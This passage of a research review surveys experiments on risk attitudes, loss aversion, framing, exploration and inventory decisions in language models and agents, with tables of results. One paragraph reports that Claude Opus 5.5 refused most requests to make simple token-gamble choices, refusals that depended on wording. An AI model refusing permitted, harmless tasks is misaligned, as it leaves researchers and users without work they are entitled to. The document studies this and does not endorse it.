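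People who delegated responded better to failure. When the game unexpectedly restarted, those whose groups had failed told their agents to pay more, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to pay less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who write instructions beforehand are calmer and react less to a free-rider. At a 50% risk, however, paying 20 and paying nothing both leave a player with 20 units on average, so giving up on the target did not lower expected earnings.

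In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) interpret such agents as commitment devices, which stop people from abandoning a plan when emotions rise during the game. A commitment preserves the original plan, whether good or bad. It would protect a client's sensible plan to sell losing shares from a moment of reluctance, but it would also preserve an order never to sell at a loss. People may not want the commitment either. After the earlier collective-risk experiments, most participants said they would rather play for themselves, possibly because the agents had left some members of a group much poorer than others.

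All of these programs did only what their designers or users had specified. Automated advice based on a formula from 1952 made the Indian broker's clients less prone to the disposition effect, so such advice can weaken a bias without advanced AI. But the formula was not trained on human writing, so these results cannot show whether a language model would add biases of its own.

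## Language models given the classic questions about risk and belief

Researchers can test a model for its own biases by giving it the questions that revealed biases in people, without asking it to choose for anyone or telling it what to value. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, so researchers usually treat each answer as if it came from a separate participant. The first such tests found many human-like errors. Several newer models avoid most of these errors and choose almost entirely by average payoff, though Anthropic's recent Opus models do not.

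### Models from 2023 and 2024

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Six questions tested preferences, including loss aversion and probability weighting, and ten tested beliefs, including base-rate neglect and anchoring. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or other. The table shows the results for the leading model from each company.

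| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across all twelve models, newer and larger ones had more human-like preferences and more rational beliefs, although the rise in human-like preferences with size was not statistically significant. Among the older models, Claude 2 made the usual human choice on only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two belief questions right.

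Bini and colleagues found similar results in a forecasting task that used the number series in which people had overestimated how long a rise would last. When forecasting the next value, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true persistence, while three smaller models overreacted much as people do. All three larger models overreacted when forecasting five steps ahead. They also did worse after being told the general form of the rule behind the series, information that had made no difference to people.

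Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings taught the models human tastes, while more data and computing power made the models better at statistics. They did not test this explanation.

Bini and colleagues' scoring also makes the result for preferences harder to interpret. One question was the pair of problems with bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000, where each choice is between a total of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. They count an answer as rational only if the model chooses the certain option in both problems. But the gamble also averages 1,500, so a model that chose only by average winnings could pick either option. If it took both gambles, its answer would count as "other", and if it chose at random in each problem, it would show the human pattern a quarter of the time.

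Asking the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers on three questions by about 29 points. An investor who warned an agent built on one of these models about loss aversion might therefore have made its choices less rational.

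These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all twelve models.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Developers have since trained many models to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared these reasoning models with conversational models, which developers train mainly to answer directly. They tested 20 models, including partly trained versions, and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of options.

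| Pair | Option A | Average of A | Option B | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and either stated the odds or listed past payoffs. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

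The benchmark was a chooser who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. This is stricter than expected utility, which allows a dislike of risk. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the benchmark at between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

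The conversational models were less rational, but their choices still did not closely resemble people's. The closest match was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's. Conversational models often changed their choice when the same two options appeared in the opposite order, while reasoning models almost never did. An agent with this weakness might pick a worse investment because of where it appears on a list, even if its client would have read the whole list.

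Ge and colleagues also report that switching between gains and losses affected conversational models more than people. Their test turns the prizes into losses, unlike the bonus problems, where the final outcomes are the same in both versions. Choosers count as consistent if they pick opposite options in the two versions, as someone who goes by averages would. But a person who takes a certain gain and gambles to avoid a certain loss, as prospect theory predicts, also picks opposite options and so counts as consistent.

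The leading models all moved away from the benchmark when they received lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the odds. Ge and colleagues call this the description–history gap. It was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for conversational models. People, by contrast, moved towards the benchmark.

People choose differently when odds are described to them than when they learn the odds from experience, partly because they stop sampling early. The models received the whole record, so their gap must have another cause. The length of the list does not seem to be the cause, since the leading conversational models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. The finding matters for agents that work from price histories or a client's past trades, because they usually receive their information as a list of past outcomes.

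### What the fitted numbers can show

To summarise the choices, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to them. Its value function uses one exponent, σ, for both gains and losses, and γ controls probability weighting as before. They then assume that the chance of picking option A depends on how much better A seems:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (V(A) − V(B))))

Here V is the value of an option, and d stands for decisiveness. When d is near zero, the choice is close to a coin toss, and when d is large, even a slight advantage in V decides it. The limits on d were 0.01 and 1,000. The table gives some of the estimates for choices with stated odds.

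| Chooser | σ | γ | d for gains | d for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.1 and people have almost the same σ and γ. With GPT-5.1's values, the formula still ranks the option with the higher average first in all three pairs, so these questions can't be used to tell whether the two share a mild bias or have none.

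The very low decisiveness of people facing losses is also ambiguous. Ge and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, so a group in which half the people firmly chose A and half firmly chose B would look as if everyone had chosen at random.

The estimates also depend heavily on the formula. In an alternative with a loss aversion parameter, λ, and a single d, the human σ fell from 0.87 to 0.04, although the fit was about as good. When both options are losses, λ multiplies the value of each, so the choices determine only the product of λ and d. None of the gambles mixed gains with losses, the case where loss aversion matters most. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as precise. The split between reasoning and conversational models is better supported, because it appears in the raw choices and persisted when the researchers reworded the questions.

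### Where the difference comes from in training

Comparisons of related models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes much of this split. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model from Alibaba, had a decisiveness of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses. A version of the same size trained for mathematics had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo 3 models from each stage of training, so researchers can compare behavior across stages. After general training on text, the model first imitates example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program can check. When the odds were stated, the smaller reasoning model already behaved almost like the finished version after the stage of imitating example answers.

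The conversational model of the same size started from that first-stage reasoning model and was then trained to imitate a different set of examples. Its decisiveness for gains fell from 1,000 to 309, and later stages had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against the idea that training on ratings makes preferences human-like, though it comes from one family of models and three pairs of options. Later training may matter more for lists of past payoffs, where the correlation between the formula's predictions and the reasoning model's choices rose from 0.61 after the first stage to 1.00 at the end.

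### More recent models and the Opus exceptions

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, provides the newest evidence. It gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a certain number of tokens between 5 and 15. The tokens had no stated use. The point at which a model switches to the certain amount measures its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5, and a lower switching point means more caution.

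OpenAI's full-size models came closer to risk neutrality with each generation: GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The newer models' answers also varied less when the wording, order or format changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models more often calculate the average payoff and act on it, since the result of that calculation doesn't depend on how the question is phrased.

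Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four leading models. Its switching point varied by 0.312 tokens (one standard deviation) between repeated runs, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing the certain amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. The other three models barely changed. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, but their scores measure variation, so its higher scores indicate less stability.

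Mikaelson and colleagues also asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human user or for another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what that user or AI would prefer. The table shows six of the nine.

| Model | For itself | For a human user | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
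| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. When choosing for a human user, Kimi K3 would give up about a fifth of the gamble's average value to get a guaranteed amount. Its caution seems to reflect a belief about people, since it was almost risk-neutral when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol made little or no distinction, as did Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, which the table leaves out.

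Four leading models, including the mostly risk-neutral GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, became more cautious when the stakes were high. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral at every stake. As the average value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount GPT-5.6 Sol would accept for certainty rose from nothing to about 8%. For Opus 5 it rose from 5% to 15%, and for Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. This caution is not necessarily a bias, since the largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million, and for most people the second $5 million would matter less than the first. But a client who tried out an agent with $1,000 could be surprised by how cautiously it managed their life savings.

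Realistic stories produced larger differences. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one with an equal chance of returning 12% or 2%. Opus 5 worked out that the uncertain fund had the higher average return but sometimes still chose the guaranteed one, explaining that a shortfall would harm pensioners more than a surplus would help them. This reasoning is consistent with expected utility theory. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious here, but they were close to neutral in almost all the other stories.

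Such a choice could reflect the model's attitude to risk or its beliefs about what a bad return would do. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes separating the two by measuring how a model's decision changes with the level of risk it perceives. Mikaelson and colleagues did not separate them for the pension story.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a human user. In a story about how much independence an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on wording, and they show little about its attitude to risk.

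Older models were more likely to let the details of the story outweigh the average payoff, and bad arithmetic was not the main reason they departed from it. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most of the models studied stated an average payoff in at least 93% of their own cases, and they rarely got it wrong. Among OpenAI's choices that did follow the average, the share in which the model ignored the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. Written reasoning may not reveal how a model decides, but the choices themselves clearly changed.

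### Losses, ownership and framing

Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with even odds and no losses, so their results don't measure loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested it directly in nine finished models, using gains and losses of up to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the usual human figure of about 2, though the highest exceed the 1.31 that one review found for people. Even so, five of the nine models took at least 94% of the gambles whose average payoff was higher than the certain option.

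Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, almost all gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down the negative side. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money. Neither pattern reliably explained the models' choices, so asking a model how a loss would feel is a poor way to predict what it will do.

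Adding a name to the prompt can change λ in an older model. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), a small study, estimated λ at 1.54 for Qwen 2.5-32B. The estimate was 0.80 when the model was told to play as either a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, which suggests that λ does not reflect a stable preference in this model.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, reversed the endowment effect by asking less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it. They saw similar results in other reasoning models. They suggest that developers have trained these models to be so helpful that they name a fair price instead of a profitable one. If so, such a model might sell a client's belongings too cheaply, an error the client would probably not have made.

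Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion and treated probabilities almost exactly as stated, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. Unlike the pair of choices in Ellsberg's paradox, that preference alone does not violate expected utility theory, because the model could be estimating the unknown chance at below 50%.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied framing in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In the original human study of the problem it used, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% when outcomes were framed as gains to 22% when they were framed as losses. For Jev, the share fell from 100% to 97%.

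The probabilities behind those choices changed much more. Describing the outcomes as losses raised Jev's probability for the risky option by an average of 34 points. In an edited version of the problem, the same change lowered it by about 11 points. These shifts would rarely affect software that simply carries out Jev's choice, but they could affect a program that acts only when the probability passes a threshold. The reversal also shows that Jev has no consistent tendency to gamble when it faces losses.

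### Whether models recognise the experiments

The training data for language models probably includes many descriptions of these experiments, with both the correct answers and the mistakes people usually make. A model might simply repeat either one. If so, a client could learn little from its answer about how it would handle an unfamiliar decision.

People often judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than simply to have the job, which cannot be true. Jev got the famous version of this problem right in all 500 attempts and an edited version wrong in all 500, so a test with only the famous version would have missed the error. In 15,000 further responses to 30 such problems, it made the mistake 54% of the time. This is a clear example of knowing a puzzle without reliably avoiding the mistake it tests.

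Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for both problems with textbook questions and altered versions that had invented content. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Most of the tests used one model, gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows the framing effect, which is the share that chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains minus the share that chose it when they were described as losses. The comparison figure for people is about 0.50.

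| Version of the problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Altered | 0.019 | 0.787 |

Naming the experiment triggered the effect, but the famous wording alone did not. The effect was larger in the altered version, so the model was not just recalling the textbook result. It may have learned how participants in framing experiments behave and applied that to a new story. But each version had only one scenario, so the difference between 0.619 and 0.787 could come from the particular stories.

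In a test of conformity, gpt-oss-120B agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. It sometimes gave the right answer first and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt. Naming the experiment can therefore lead some models to act out a bias, so results from such prompts should not count as evidence of the model's own bias.

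Anchors did not move the model's typical answer for well-known facts, but for invented quantities they moved it almost all the way to the anchor. Relying on the anchor may have been sensible there, since it was the only number available. A more useful test would use quantities about which the model has partial information, as an agent often does when it estimates a fair price. Jev suggests that some effect could remain in such cases. An irrelevant dice roll of 9 instead of 3 raised its recommended prison sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for people in an earlier study.

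Money already spent on a bad project raises people's willingness to continue it by about 35 points. Bose found no such sunk-cost effect in any version. The questions stated that continuing had poor prospects, which made the right answer fairly obvious. Jev also rejected further investment every time, though past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% or less to between 6% and 9%. An agent that has paid to search for something may behave differently.

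A model can also pick up a bias from text in its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion, which estimated people's loss aversion coefficient (λ) at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. The more loss aversion the text reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even when the text described it as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have treated the questions as being about the people in the research.

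In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih left out that instruction and told the models that two invented currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Anyone would take the larger amount, so the choice is not evidence that people like that currency more. The models still favoured the one that people had chosen. This tendency to follow people's choices could explain why a summary of prospect theory made earlier models less rational. An agent that reads investors' comments before trading might copy their habits in the same way.

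### Whether the findings conflict

Bini and colleagues found that models' preferences became more human as the models advanced, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models became more neutral toward risk. The results are compatible because the studies cover different generations of models. The most advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4, are among the oldest in the later study by Mikaelson and colleagues, where GPT-4 was still averse to risk.

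A model's training seems to matter more than its age, since Ge and colleagues found large differences between models from the same developer and period. Extra reasoning at the moment of choice cannot fully explain the difference between older and newer models, because OpenAI's newer models were still more neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues turned off extended reasoning. Some of the prompts in that comparison did, however, ask for an explanation before the choice.

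*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models it tested were averse to risk, by amounts that differed between developers. The models chose between investments by producing a single token, roughly a word or part of one. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with low risk and 12% with higher risk. Moving an option to another position, or adding a third one that was clearly worse, also changed how strongly the models favoured one investment over another, though this affected the choice itself mainly when the two were nearly equal.

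A model that must answer in a single token has no room to work anything out, so models might calculate when they can and otherwise fall back on learned caution. The subject of investing could also explain the caution, since much published investment advice recommends it and the pension story made even GPT-5.6 Sol cautious. Giving the same models the same investments with and without time to reason could separate these explanations.

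Neither explains why Opus 5 is so much more cautious than other recent models with time to reason. Anthropic's training is the most likely cause, though nobody has shown which part of it is responsible. Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can set a model's attitude to risk. They trained an open model to match several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices followed the targets closely. So more capable models will not necessarily become risk-neutral.

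Recent models have been tested least on unlikely outcomes, where people's probability weighting has its largest effects. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds, as did Marks and Vollberg, and only one of the three pairs in Ge and colleagues' study had a chance as low as 10%. A model that chooses perfectly at even odds could still overpay for insurance against an unlikely loss.

### What a test without a principal leaves out

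None of these experiments can show whether a model picks up a bias from the person it chooses for, because none gives the model a particular person's instructions or past choices. Even when Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for a human user, the prompt didn't describe that user. Opus 5's extra caution reflected an assumption about people in general. It would be wrong for a client who doesn't mind risk, just as GPT-5.6 Sol's neutrality would be wrong for one who has good reason to dislike it. Either model might choose differently if it had more information about the client.

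Buchanan and Foster point out that nobody can specify their preferences in advance for every decision an agent might face. When the instructions don't cover a choice, the agent follows the model's default. If a client asks an agent to "invest this sensibly", the share of the money that goes into risky assets could depend on which company made the model.

Single questions also leave out most of what an agent does over time. A one-off gamble has no purchase price, so it cannot show whether a model holds on to losing shares. Ouyang and Sui could detect a tendency to sell winners because their agents traded repeatedly.

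## Agents that learn from outcomes, search or trade

An agent that searches, trades or restocks a shop over many steps has to gather some of its information itself, whereas a question about a gamble gives the model every number it needs. Each of the agent's choices affects what it learns next, so it may never see the evidence that would correct an early mistake.

### Two planets with unknown odds

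In the simplest test of learning from outcomes, the two-armed bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with fixed but unknown chances of a reward. The option that has done better so far is usually the better choice for the next round, but trying the other might show that it has the higher chance of a reward.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) gave this task to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models chose between Planet X and Planet Y, and each visit yielded either gold coins or nothing. The prompt listed all earlier visits, and the models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials.

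In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. The models almost always visited planet X first, which the prompt also named first. In 90% to 97% of runs with the least random output settings, they chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials. They switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded visits. People in an earlier experiment usually divided their choices much more evenly.

To explain the habit, Wang and colleagues fitted an update rule like the one used for people, but with a single learning rate, A, for good and bad surprises alike:

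new V = V + A × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for coins and 0 for nothing, and V starts at 0 for each planet. The chance of choosing a planet depends on the gap between the two values, as in the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to gambles, with τ (tau) measuring decisiveness. The estimated learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed.

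Suppose A is 0.15 and the agent always picks the planet with the higher value. If the first visit to X gives a reward, V(X) rises to 0.15. Later visits without a reward lower it, to 0.13 after one and 0.03 after ten, but it always stays above V(Y), which is still 0. The agent therefore never visits Y, even if Y would give a reward every time.

A low learning rate also helps the habit persist if the agent does try Y. Once V(X) has settled near 0.25, one lucky visit to Y raises V(Y) only to 0.15, so the agent returns to X. If A were 0.5, the same visit would raise V(Y) to 0.5, and the agent would switch.

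The fitted numbers do not fully explain the behaviour, however. With values of 0.25 and 0 and a τ of 5, the choice formula predicts a visit to Y about 22% of the time, far more often than the models switched. The models may have favoured the higher-valued option more strongly than the cap on τ allowed, or they may have repeated their last choice regardless of the reward, a tendency the formula leaves out.

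Sticking to one planet did not reduce wins in this version, because both planets produced wins equally often. In the other version, X produced a win 75% of the time and Y 25%. Except at the most random settings, the models generally came close to the 75 wins that an ideal player would average, and they rarely checked Y again. But the models also tended to try X first, and the experiment did not include the harder case, where the agent's first choice is the worse one.

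Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, created a similar difficulty by giving three options misleading names. The models could reason before choosing, and in the simplest version the options always paid 75, 50 and 25. The table shows the range of each model's losses over three scenarios, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). A standard learning algorithm that ignores names scored 0.15.

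| Model | Random names | Worst option named "Highest", best named "Lowest" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |

Trying the option called "Highest" first is reasonable, but two of the models often failed to try each of the others even once, which would have exposed the misleading names. Reasoning alone therefore does not guarantee exploration. Models explored much more when the researchers subtracted 100 from every payoff, which made all the results negative but left the differences between options unchanged. An agent might therefore keep a mediocre supplier that yields a small profit but look for alternatives to one that yields a small loss.

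### Similar averages from a different way of learning

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, over 100 rounds. After each choice, participants saw what both options had paid, so they did not need to explore. The table shows two of the four tasks, in which the safe option always paid 0. The models' figures come from the version that repeated the full history in every prompt.

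| Risky option | Average payoff | People choosing it | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 33% | 16% |

People and models both chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did, but for different reasons. The models mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. That rule predicted 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and prompt, and 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were most likely to choose it three rounds after the loss, then gradually became warier, as if they thought another loss was due.

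With a learning rate of 1, the update rule always follows the last round's winner, but Wang and colleagues estimated rates far below 1. A difference between the tasks could explain this. On the planets, an agent that stays with X learns nothing new about Y, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky's models saw in every round whether the other option had done better. A learning rate estimated in one task may therefore be of little use for predicting how an agent will learn in another. Neither study estimated separate rates for good and bad news, so they do not show whether models share the asymmetry that some experiments have found in people.

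### Ordering stock before demand is known

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want, and unsold units are worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) set the price at 12 francs a unit and the cost at either 3 or 9. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

One more unit is worth ordering as long as the price multiplied by the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. The best order, q, is therefore the point at which:

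P(demand ≤ q) = (price − cost) ÷ price

At a cost of 3 francs, this ratio is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so the best order is 225. At that point, another unit has a 25% chance of bringing in 12 francs, so its expected revenue is 3 francs, the same as its cost. At a cost of 9 francs, the ratio is 25% and the best order is 75.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B each played 15 rounds at a time, with the demand and their profit reported after each round. The table compares their average orders with those of people in a 2000 experiment. The last column gives the average profit per round for a seller who always placed the order shown for a cost of 9.

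| Who ordered | Average order, cost 3 | Average order, cost 9 | Average profit, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −22 |

People and models ordered too little when the margin was high and too much when it was low. The usual explanation is that people anchor on average demand, about 150, and adjust too little. This fits the people's orders, which lay between 150 and the best order at both costs, but not the models' orders at a cost of 9, which were above 150. GPT-4 hardly responded to the cost. At a cost of 3 its error lost little profit, since always ordering 182 earns only about 4% less than the maximum, but at a cost of 9 any order above 151 loses money on average.

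The models also chased demand, moving their next order towards the previous round's demand. This is a mistake, because they already knew the range of demand and one round's demand doesn't help predict the next. Some of this movement could be chance, because a seller who picked orders at random from the same range as demand would move towards the previous round's demand two-thirds of the time. But after its largest errors, GPT-4o moved that way in 83% to 100% of cases, while people usually kept their order the same.

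Feedback did not remove the ordering bias. When demand was evenly spread, the average error of both GPT models grew slightly over the rounds. GPT-4's error shrank when demand had a long upper tail, but its orders in that case had started closer to the best ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even when the prompt contains the formula, but their figures show a large improvement in the GPT models. When an experiment supplied the formula and changed the demand range to 901–1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best ones. GPT-4's average orders were 13 units too low at the high margin and 5 too high at the low one, compared with 43 and 100 before. LLaMA-8B still ordered about 1,000 units at either margin. The formula may not account for all of the improvement, because the demand range changed too. GPT-4 sometimes worked out an answer and then changed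 it "to mitigate surplus risk".

The higher range was meant to test whether risk aversion caused the bias. It ensured that no order could lose money overall, but profits still varied, so it removed losses but not risk. Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-4's worse performance as a "paradox of intelligence", in which a more sophisticated model overthinks. But GPT-4o is the newer of the two models, so its better results are not very surprising.

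Newer models can still benefit from a standard algorithm's advice. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on 1,320 inventory problems when it worked alone and 0.538 when it also received the algorithm's recommendation, which it was free to overrule. Errors can also build up when several agents order from one another. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of models reproduced the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the shop back to the factory, though the models' orders varied less than people's.

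### Searching for an answer

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, most of them much newer than those in the stock experiments. The agents answered questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a certain symposium. They could search a small set of very short documents and open any result to read it in full. Because the researchers had written every document, they could track whether an agent found the evidence it needed, opened it and drew the right conclusion.

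The anchoring test used three documents that supported the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. The first page of results always showed one of each, plus an irrelevant document, and the test varied only whether the document supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. In the sunk-cost test, the agent's record already contained ten steps along a dead end, or ten irrelevant steps of the same length. In the confirmation test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

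The table gives the effects in percentage points. The anchoring columns show how much more often agents gave the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first. The sunk-cost column shows how much less often they switched to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps.

| Model | Anchoring, with search | Anchoring, "passive" | Sunk cost | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion |
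|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0 | Not tested | Too many missing answers |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
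| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 21.5 |

In the "passive" condition, the model had no search tool and received all five relevant documents in full, with either a right or a wrong one first. The two conditions differ in more than whether the agent searches, so the near-zero results may not mean that order matters only when an agent searches.

A passive model received three documents on one side and two on the other, so it could find the right answer by counting them. A searching agent started with one document on each side and had only three actions, including the first search. If it opened both documents, it had no action left to find a third, and the order of the results could easily break the tie. Order could also affect which documents the agent opened, whereas a passive model received all the text.

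The passive figure is also based only on wrong answers. GLM-5 gave no wrong answers in either order, partly because it declined to choose in about two-thirds of cases. It gave the right answer 60 times out of 200 when a wrong document came first and 73 times when a right one came first, so order may have had an effect that this figure doesn't reflect. A fairer comparison would give a model the full text of one right and one wrong document, without search.

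Models went wrong at different stages. When a wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document with the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document with the right answer in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

The sunk-cost result differs from the result on text questions, where Bose found that past spending had no effect. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every trial without a history, in 87% of trials after irrelevant steps and in 23.5% after a dead end. But describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no clear difference for any model. The agents may therefore be continuing whatever pattern is in their record, rather than showing a reluctance to waste their own effort.

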